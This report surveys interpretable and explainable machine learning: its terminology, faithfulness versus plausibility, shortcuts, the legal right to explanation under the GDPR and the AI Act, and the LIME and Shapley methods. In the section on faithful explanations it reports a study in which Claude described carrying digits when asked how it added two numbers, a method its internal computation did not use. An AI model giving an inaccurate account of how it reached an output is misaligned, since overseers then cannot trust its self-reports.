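# Why interpretable and explainable machine learning is valued: explaining predictions, learning from models and making them more robust

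## What do transparency, interpretability and explanation mean?

Research on interpretable and explainable machine learning tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. The demand comes mainly from people who want to know why they received a particular prediction, researchers who hope to learn from the patterns a model has found, and developers who want models that fail less often. Researchers use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explanation" in overlapping and sometimes opposite senses.

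### Models, features and black boxes

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A training algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs closely match the known answers in a set of examples. The model's inputs are measurable properties of a case, called features, and its output for a new case is called a prediction.

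Amazon's streaming service Prime Video, for example, has tended to freeze all code changes around events such as live football matches, because an outage during one is hard to repair in time. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, by Kurup, Suh and colleagues, describes a model that could make the freeze more selective. This is a form of defect prediction, which estimates which files, changes or lines of a program are likely to contain bugs. The model scores the risk of each commit, a bundle of edits that a programmer submits together. It uses 28 features of the commit, such as the number of lines added, how deeply the code nests one condition inside another, and how often it breaks style rules. A commit that scores above 0.2 would go to a human for review. The team trained the model on 149 commits that engineers had linked to real incidents and 2,831 others.

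The best version adds up the outputs of many decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. In tests it caught about 79% of the risky commits, and about 93% of the commits it flagged were risky. But an engineer whose commit scores 0.6 has no easy way to find out why. Even if Amazon printed every parameter of every tree, it would not help much.

Researchers call such a model a black box. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the term covers both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and one that its owner keeps secret. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make the function easier to comprehend. Meta owns a language model that scores its code changes for risk and can inspect it, but still describes explaining such models as an open area of research in *The state of the research*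 (2025).

### Following the model, or explaining it afterwards

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) sorted the many meanings of interpretability into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and it can apply to the whole model, its parts or the algorithm that trained it. Post-hoc explanation covers useful information that people extract from a trained model, often without understanding how the model works.

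A model is transparent as a whole, or simulatable, if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Suppose the commit model were just two rules: flag any commit that nests conditions more than five deep, and flag any that touches more than ten files and breaks a naming rule. A reviewer could apply these in their head. A weighted sum of 28 features would take a calculator and a few minutes. Hundreds of trees would take far longer, and the reviewer would probably have little understanding of the resulting number. A model's size matters as well as its type. Lipton notes that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree can also be easy to follow for one case, which uses a single short path, but too large to understand as a whole.

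Transparency of the parts, which Lipton calls decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. In a weighted sum, the weight on nesting depth would be the amount each extra level adds to the score. These interpretations are fragile. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age or infancy. The weight on "lines added" could also change sign if "files changed" were included in the model.

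The names of Prime Video's inputs are also clearer than the quantities behind them. A language model does the counting for the size and complexity features, and when Kurup and colleagues compared its counts on 60 samples with those of conventional scripts, the correlation was 0.73, out of a maximum of 1. For commits that touch several files, the risk model receives the average across those files. A "nesting depth of 3" may therefore be an average of slightly wrong counts from one complicated file and several trivial ones.

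Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained, not why it makes a particular prediction, such as flagging a commit. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets. That guarantee would be of some use to a team that retrains its commit model every month. Neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Boosted trees, which Prime Video used, fall somewhere in between. Their training procedure is easy to describe, but it picks one split at a time and may not find the best set of trees.

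The Prime Video team tried a more transparent option, logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. It scored 0.145, against 0.846 for the boosted trees, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines the share of risky commits caught with the share of flags that were right. Given that gap, a team will want to keep the trees and look for post-hoc explanations of what they do. For a flagged commit, the explanation might be a sentence that names the deep nesting, a highlight on the suspicious lines, as in Meta's tool, or a list of the most similar earlier commits with a note of what each one broke. This approach keeps all the model's accuracy, but the explanation is now separate from the computation and may not match it.

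### Definitions that conflict

Lipton used "interpretability" as an umbrella term for both families, but other writers defined the terms differently. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology and borrowed a definition from earlier work. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted a definition that could be tested in experiments. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tried to organize the whole field's vocabulary. Haji Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, did the same for research on software.

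| Work | Interpretability | Explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" | Explainability is a synonym; an explanation is one route to the understanding |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" | No separate definition of explainability |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | A passive property: how far the model makes sense to an observer (also called transparency) | An active one: anything done to clarify the model's internal functions |
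| Rudin | A restriction on the model's form, so that it is useful to someone or obeys known structure in the domain | A second model that imitates a black box |
| Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues | The cause-and-effect relation between inputs and outputs | The internal logic and mechanics of the model |

These definitions differ in substance. The software review places a model's internal logic under explainability, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use interpretability to mean that a model is understandable as it stands. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants likewise took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings.

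A vendor might advertise an "interpretable" commit-scoring model. By the software review's definition, the model qualifies if buyers can see that the score rises with nesting depth. Rudin's definition requires the model itself to have a restricted form, so hundreds of trees with charts attached would not qualify. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues dropped their own distinction between the terms when they collected studies, because so many of the studies use them interchangeably. That is sensible for a literature search, but it means that the review's totals mix the two ideas.

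Specialists also have trouble with these terms. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa. Its writers say that they too find the literature hard to follow. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still found the terminology inconsistent.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, tried to settle the question with mathematics. Let *m* be the model, *h* the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into human terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

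τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)).

The equation holds when running the model and translating its answer gives the same result as translating the input and reasoning through the case oneself. Under this definition, interpretability is relative to a person, and it comes in degrees because the equation may hold for some inputs and fail for others. Checking every possible input is hard. Even if Prime Video's 28 features were all yes-or-no questions, they would allow about 268 million combinations, so Barbiero and colleagues compress the features into a small set of concepts. A deeper worry is that the equation compares only results, so a user could match every output and still be wrong about how the model produced it.

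Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that a model's interpretability depends on the person. For example, the people who build a commit model, the engineer whose change it flags and the manager who decides on the release have different goals, and a model that meets the needs of one may be unclear to the others. The paper also distinguishes an explanation, which is information that a system provides, from the understanding that a person gains from it.

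### The usage from here on

There is no consensus on what these terms mean, so this report uses one set of definitions throughout. They are close to those in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023), which builds on Rudin's work.

Transparency is the degree to which a person can follow how a model works. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model's decisions by examining the model alone. The two usually go together, and Leblanc treats transparency as one aspect of interpretability, but a model can be transparent without being interpretable. For example, if a weighted sum's features are labelled only f1 to f28, anyone can follow the arithmetic without being able to tell from it what was wrong with the commit. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "interpretability" in nearly the same sense, for a quality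 that designers build into the model, but uses "transparency" to mean disclosure. That sense is common in policy writing, and a complicated model can meet it without anyone understanding the model.

An explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced an output. It is post-hoc if a separate procedure produces it for a finished model. A readable model, such as the two-rule list, is simple enough to need no separate explanation. Attaching explanations to a black box therefore gives the user something else to look at without making the model itself more interpretable. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows that a decision was good without necessarily describing how it was made. "This commit deserved its flag, because it deletes a safety check" is a justification, and it can be true even if the model has no feature for safety checks.

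Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as one commit's score, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, such as which features matter most across all commits.

A model-specific explanation method works for one family of models because it uses their internal structure, such as the splits in decision trees, which one such method counts. Model-agnostic methods work on any model, since they only require feeding in inputs and recording outputs. LIME, a well-known model-agnostic method, fits a small model around one prediction. Like methods based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, it produces attributions, which are explanations that score each feature's part in the prediction.

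### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on. Plausibility is how well it matches the reasons a person expects. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers must measure the two separately, because an explanation can have either without the other.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of the company's AI model, Claude, as it added 36 and 59. It found parallel computations, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Any reader would accept that explanation because the method is correct, but it isn't how Claude did the sum. Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic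 from text in which people explain it, while having to develop its own way of doing it.

People can't catch such errors by inspection. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation wouldn't need it. An explanation that helps users also isn't necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed the model's reasons.

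An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of a black box that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in American data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and suggest that a person is high-risk because they are black. That explanation would be false, because the black box doesn't use race. Some papers use "fidelity" to mean agreement between outputs, while others use it to mean faithfulness to how the model works, so a high fidelity score may show only that the outputs match.

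An explanation simpler than the model cannot be perfectly faithful because, as Rudin observes, a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. Jacovi and Goldberg start from much the same premise but argue for assessing how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This is hard to measure because nobody observes a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

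### Shortcuts, distribution shift and robustness

A faithful explanation may be unwelcome because it may show that the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. For example, if one accident-prone team at Prime Video wrote unusually long comments, a model could learn to flag long comments.

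Real detectors of security flaws show signs of this. *UntrustVul* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a function whose flaw is on line 7, where the program opens a file without a necessary check. A detector correctly called the function vulnerable, with nearly 100% confidence, but the attribution assigned only 8% to line 7 and 27% to a line in a different branch of the code. Either the detector relied on the wrong lines or the attribution misreported what it relied on, and this example alone doesn't show which. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by editing the code. On average, detectors still reported "vulnerable" after about 84% of the edits that removed the vulnerable feature, so they must have been responding largely to something else.

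Shortcuts do the most damage under distribution shift, when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. Sometimes using the model causes the shift. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively and more of them survived. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

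Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when inputs change in ways that should not matter, or when the data shift. Renaming a variable does not change what a program does, but it can change the number of naming violations, which is one of the commit model's features, and may therefore change the score. Kurup and colleagues trained and tested their model on commits from the same collection, first Prime Video's and then, separately, a public one. The figure of 0.846 therefore measures accuracy on commits similar to those in the training data, and does not show how accurate the model would be on a codebase it had never trained on.

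## What reasons are given for wanting explainable models?

People at Prime Video could have different reasons for wanting to know why a model flagged a commit. The programmer who wrote the commit may want to dispute the flag, and the release manager may want to know whether it is safe to overrule it. The team that maintains the model may suspect that it relies on a shortcut. Someone who studies software quality may wonder whether deep nesting really leads to outages. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), a widely cited survey of explainable AI, groups the published reasons similarly. People want explanations to justify decisions, control systems, improve them and discover something new.

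### Four arguments and their premises

One reason for wanting explainable models is to justify decisions to the people they affect. Someone who is refused a loan should be able to object if the refusal was wrong or unfair. They can't object effectively without knowing the grounds, so if a model made the decision, its owner owes them an explanation. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that obscure algorithms leave people unable to challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing.

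This argument works only if the explanation is faithful to the model. A lender could defend a refusal with a good reason that the model never used, which Miller would call a justification, not an explanation. The applicant might then spend weeks disproving a point that had no effect on the decision.

Adadi and Berrada argue that explanations help people control a system, because someone who understands its behaviour can notice unknown flaws and correct them before they do much harm. This assumes that explanations reveal errors the output alone would not, and that the supervisor has the time, knowledge and authority to act on them. For example, a release manager can reasonably overrule a high risk score if the explanation is deep nesting in a file that never reaches customers. But explanations do not help if they look alike for correct and incorrect flags. Lipton adds that supervision is worth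 keeping if the model fails on cases that people would get right, but if it fails only where people fail too, handing over control is not expected to make results worse.

Developers want explanations because a fault is easier to fix once they know its cause. For this to work, the explanation has to identify a real fault, and the developers need a remedy that doesn't introduce another. Suppose the commit model does rely on long comments. The team could delete comments from its data, collect commits from more teams or penalise the model for using comments, but they couldn't tell from the explanation which would work. Experiments are needed to find out whether such repairs make models more robust.

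One reason for wanting explainable models is to learn about the world from them. An accurate model may have picked up a pattern that no human has noticed, and an explanation could put that pattern into words. Lipton's examples are simple regression models that might reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between the drug thalidomide and birth defects. But a model trained to predict learns associations, and an unobserved factor may cause both of the things it associates, so the explanation is a hypothesis that still has to be tested. For example, deeply nested code might precede outages only because it is in the oldest and busiest parts of a system, in which case rewriting it would not prevent them.

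### When a score is not enough

All four arguments assume that a good test score doesn't measure everything people want from a model. Lipton sees this as the common thread in the literature. A score depends only on the model's predictions and the right answers, so people who already have it and still ask for an explanation must want something it doesn't measure. For example, an employer's hiring model should select productive staff and also be ethical and legal, but nobody can write ethics or legality into the training objective as a simple number.

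Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanations comes from incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of the problem omits something that matters. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they can't calculate an error bar for a consideration missing from the problem statement.

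They describe five situations in which this happens:

- In science the goal is knowledge, and nobody has a complete formal statement of what counts as knowledge.
- In safety work, a complex system can fail in more ways than anyone can list and test.
- In ethics, a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode fully, and a designer may not have thought of every bias in advance.
- A model may pursue a proxy for the real goal. A clinical system might aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the treatment.
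- Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that nobody fully understands, so that people have to settle the trade-off case by case.

By the same reasoning, explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention sorting mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. Lives depend on collision avoidance, so high stakes alone don't create a need for explanation.

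It is hard to know when a problem has been studied well enough. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk accurately reflected its data. A hospital that looked only at the model's test scores would not have seen that the problem statement omitted the effect of treatment.

Lipton also lists what people hope interpretability will bring: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. The argument from discovery rests on the hope of learning about causes. Transferability means that a model keeps working in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Informativeness applies to models that advise people. Lipton compares such a model to a PhD supervisor who, when a student asks where to submit a paper, names one conference and says nothing more. Even if the advice is sound, the student can't combine it with what she already knows.

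Trust is the hardest of these reasons to define. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a record of accuracy should be enough, and interpretability adds nothing. It may only mean feeling at ease with the model, which an explanation can produce without being useful. Lipton's more demanding sense is confidence that the model will perform well on the real goals in the setting where it is used, including goals that its score doesn't measure. When a study reports "increased trust", the term could have any of these meanings.

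The goals of explainability can also conflict. The American credit-scoring company FICO used logistic regression partly because it is interpretable, but borrowers can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, for example by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same. An explanation that helps one applicant contest a refusal may help others game the score, making it a less accurate predictor of repayment.

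### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the agency wanted users to be able to understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. It paid 11 teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The teams worked on helping analysts who sift large amounts of data and operators who supervise autonomous machines.

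The programme popularised the abbreviation XAI, which researchers had already used in 2004, and gave the field a way to judge success. Teams had to measure whether users were satisfied with an explanation, could predict what the system would do, performed better with the explanation, and trusted the system appropriately. An explanation that made an analyst more confident in a wrong answer would fail the trust test, even if the analyst liked it. These measures focused the research agenda on users more than on developers who want to find faults in a model.

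### The legal right to an explanation

The European Union has written the argument from justification into law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. These exceptions still require safeguards, which in the contract and consent cases include at least the right to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision.

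Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. Article 22 could still apply to the agency even though it had only supplied the score. As the law firm Arthur Cox recounts in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the same court had ruled in 2023 that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws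 strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

When CK asked for the logic, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The Vienna court hearing her case said the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy. An expert the court appointed thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have to disclose a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

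The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse a failure to explain it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

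Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A national law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, while "concise and intelligible" rules out the model itself, which is the only perfectly faithful explanation. The Court's suggestion is a sensible way to reconcile these requirements. "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years" is short, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing that input and running the model again. It comes close to Lipton's demand, made nine years earlier, that legally required explanations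 rest on claims people can test and contest. But it doesn't show whether length of residence is a fair criterion, and it may be only one of many changes that would have reversed the result.

The GDPR right does not cover most uses of models. An engineer at Prime Video could hardly invoke it, since a human reviews the flagged commit and a delayed release is not a significant effect under the law. The EU's AI Act goes further in letting people obtain an explanation even when a human made the decision based on an AI system's output, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. This right applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring, but not to those listed under critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or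 fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the general date, so read literally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the provisions that classify a system as high-risk, and without them it is doubtful that anyone can yet use the right. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the rules on Annex III systems and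 no separate date for Article 86.

If a high-risk system is already in use when those rules start to apply, the amended Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For now, someone refused credit by an algorithm would do better to rely on the GDPR.

BEUC campaigned for Article 86. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, welcomed it in *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) but doubted that it would make much practical difference. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Under the Court's current reading of the GDPR, that mainly means decisions in which a human took part.

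### Explanations for people and explanations for testing models

The legal right serves the person who receives a decision. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that researchers have concentrated on that person and neglected the people who build and test models. They divide the field into two cultures, BLUE and RED, named after the teams that defend and attack computer systems in security exercises. BLUE explanations are meant for customers, patients and other lay users, and support human values such as responsibility, legality, trust and ethics. RED explanations help developers and auditors with research, exploration and debugging.

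A bank customer needs a simple explanation, usually after the model has made its decision. An engineer who wants the model to work in nearly every case needs explanations mostly during development, and these can be complicated as long as they are faithful to the model. On this view, a user study with lay people is the wrong test for a debugging tool that lay people will never see. Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers often ask for such studies anyway, which makes advanced methods for developers harder to publish.

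They make a similar point about medical images. Researchers often grade an explanation by how closely it matches a doctor's outline of the tumour. An explanation that highlights another part of the scan gets a poor grade, even if it accurately shows that the model relies on the wrong area. Developers would badly want to know about that flaw, but they could miss it if they rejected explanations for being implausible.

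As evidence that debugging is neglected, they reviewed highly cited surveys of the field from 2023 and found that most dwelt on trustworthiness, user rights and lay audiences, while few concentrated on debugging. This is suggestive, but the sample is small and covers a single year, and surveys may not reflect what researchers build. The colour-coded cultures also overlap, as Biecek and Samek partly concede. They cite Lipton's paper as typical of the BLUE culture, though it discusses changing conditions and deliberately manipulated inputs at some length. Similarly, if a bank finds that its model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, it has found both a bug and a breach of people's rights.

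### Objections

Other critics doubt that explanations are the right tool for either purpose. In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake, but want decisions that are justified or free of discrimination, which they can often get more directly. For example, one can check whether a lender's model discriminates by comparing its decisions across groups and examining its training data, without understanding how the model works inside.

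Doshi-Velez and Kim partly agree, noting that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once people had formally defined those goals. They would disagree about goals that nobody has defined. Comparing groups reveals discrimination only against groups that someone thought to compare, and few people would have thought to test whether a pneumonia model favours asthma patients. Even so, given Krishnan's argument, it is fair to expect anyone who asks for an explanation to say what it is for and why a direct test wouldn't do.

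In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the bioethicist Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. They were right to do so because the evidence showed that patients benefited. Many other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is poor, proof that an AI system is accurate can matter more than an explanation of how it reaches its results.

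The comparison with drugs is a good one, but most models are not tested to the same standard. In a drug trial, some patients get the drug and others don't, and researchers measure how they fare. Models are usually tested by comparing their predictions with past records, and the pneumonia model could pass that test and still endanger patients in use. A drug's composition is also the same in every hospital, while developers retrain models and hospitals change their equipment and record-keeping. London does ask that models be validated for particular tasks and used only for those. Explanations may still help to show where a validated result is unlikely to hold.

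Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, criticize explanations of single cases. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and a heat map highlights part of one lung. The map shows which area was important to the diagnosis but not what the model detected there, which might be a sign of disease or an irrelevant detail of the image. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model relied on the same signs a doctor would. The doctor therefore can't tell from the map whether to accept the diagnosis. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. Much like Biecek and Samek, they do consider explanations useful for auditing models and finding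 their faults.

This objection is strong against using an explanation as evidence that a particular output is correct, but weaker against providing one so that a person can exercise the right to contest a decision. CK needed to know which facts had counted against her, rather than to be reassured that her credit score was accurate. A tested statement about what would have changed the result can supply at least some of that information.

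### From arguments to testable claims

Most of these disputes turn on premises that an experiment could refute. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) urges researchers to go beyond repairing flawed methods and ask what allowed the flaws to go unnoticed. One safeguard is to say in advance what result would count against a claim. For the four arguments, the claims might look like this:

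| Reason | Claim about models | Claim about people | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify | The explanation names inputs that really affected the output | Recipients become better at telling wrong decisions from right ones | Changing the named inputs leaves the output as it was, or recipients contest right and wrong decisions equally often |
| Control | Explanations of wrong outputs differ from explanations of right ones | Supervisors reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice | Supervisors accept or reject everything more often, whether or not it is right |
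| Improve | Explanations locate real shortcuts | Developers who see them build models that cope better with changed data | The repaired model does no better on changed data than one repaired without explanations |
| Discover | The pattern also holds in data from elsewhere | Experts turn it into a hypothesis that an experiment confirms | The pattern disappears in new data, or changing the supposed cause has no effect |

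Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways of testing such claims. The most direct is to have experts do the real task, which is slow and expensive. Cheaper studies give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation or saying what would have to change to get a different output. Asking people which of two explanations they prefer is easier still, but it mostly measures how plausible the explanations seem. The third way replaces people with a proxy, such as the number of rules in a list. A proxy is informative only if earlier studies with people have validated it, for example by showing that shorter lists are easier to use. Developers can test claims about models without recruiting anyone, by changing an input and watching the output.

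One could test the argument from control directly for the commit model by giving release managers past commits with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. One group would see only the model's score, and another would also see its explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim would add a group that sees explanations written by people, to show how much a good explanation can help on this task. The model's explanations have helped if the managers who see them approve fewer of the commits that caused outages without holding back more of the harmless ones. If those managers only report more confidence in the model, the result does not support the argument from control.

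## How is a single prediction explained, and does the explanation match the model?

Four common methods for explaining a single prediction are LIME, Shapley values, input gradients and counterfactual explanations. Each measures or calculates how changing the input affects the output. They differ in which changes they consider and how they summarise the results, so they can give different explanations of the same prediction even when all of them work as intended.

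### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on the fact that a complicated function often looks almost straight close up. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. For a model that sorts messages by topic, it has four steps:

1. List the parts of the input that a person would recognise, in this case the words of the message.
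2. Make several thousand altered copies, each with a random set of words deleted, and record the model's output for every copy.
3. Weight the copies by closeness, so that a copy missing two words counts for more than one missing twenty.
4. Fit a weighted sum of at most *K* words to the recorded outputs. Its weights are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of input *x* is

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*) ].

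Here *f* is the black box, *G* is the set of simple models to choose from, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which becomes infinite above *K* words. The term *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

*L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*, and *z*′ records which words each copy still has. The closeness weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²), where *D* is a distance function and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

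Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which showed that the model had learned to use words from message headers as a shortcut. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The user has to make several choices that affect the result. If the parts are patches of an image, weights on them cannot show that a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint is in every patch. The user also has to choose σ, which has no correct value. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well, though the user can measure how bad the fit is.

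A second run of LIME draws different copies and can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this because distant copies have little influence, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Users can easily check whether the weights change by running LIME again with a new random seed.

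### Shapley values: dividing up a prediction

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. When used to explain a prediction, they divide the difference between that prediction and the average prediction among the features.

Suppose a defect predictor uses a file's size, its number of recent changes and its number of authors. The predicted risk is 0.10 with no features known, 0.30 with only the size known, 0.40 with only the recent changes known and 0.80 with both known. The number of authors never changes the predicted risk. The explanation therefore has to divide the increase of 0.70 among the features.

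Removing one feature at a time overstates the two features' combined effect. The risk falls from 0.80 to 0.40 without the size and to 0.30 without the recent changes, which gives shares of 0.40 and 0.50. These sum to 0.90, but there is only 0.70 to explain. Adding each feature to an empty set gives shares of 0.20 and 0.30, which sum to only 0.50. Both sums are wrong because the features interact, and together they raise the risk by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. Removal counts this extra 0.20 twice, and addition leaves it out.

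A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the prediction over every order in which the features could be added. Size adds 0.20 in the half of the orders where it comes before recent changes and 0.40 in the half where it comes after them, so its Shapley value is 0.30.

| Feature | Effect when added to nothing | Effect when removed from the full set | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
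| File size | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Recent changes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Number of authors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

For *n* features, the general formula is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For file size, this fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two features alone and 1/3 for both together. The sum is 0.20/3 + 0.40/6 + 0.20/6 + 0.40/3, which again equals 0.30.

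*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the popular method SHAP on this formula. It proves that, among explanations that give each feature a score and add up the scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores plus the base value (here 0.10) sum to the prediction, an absent feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

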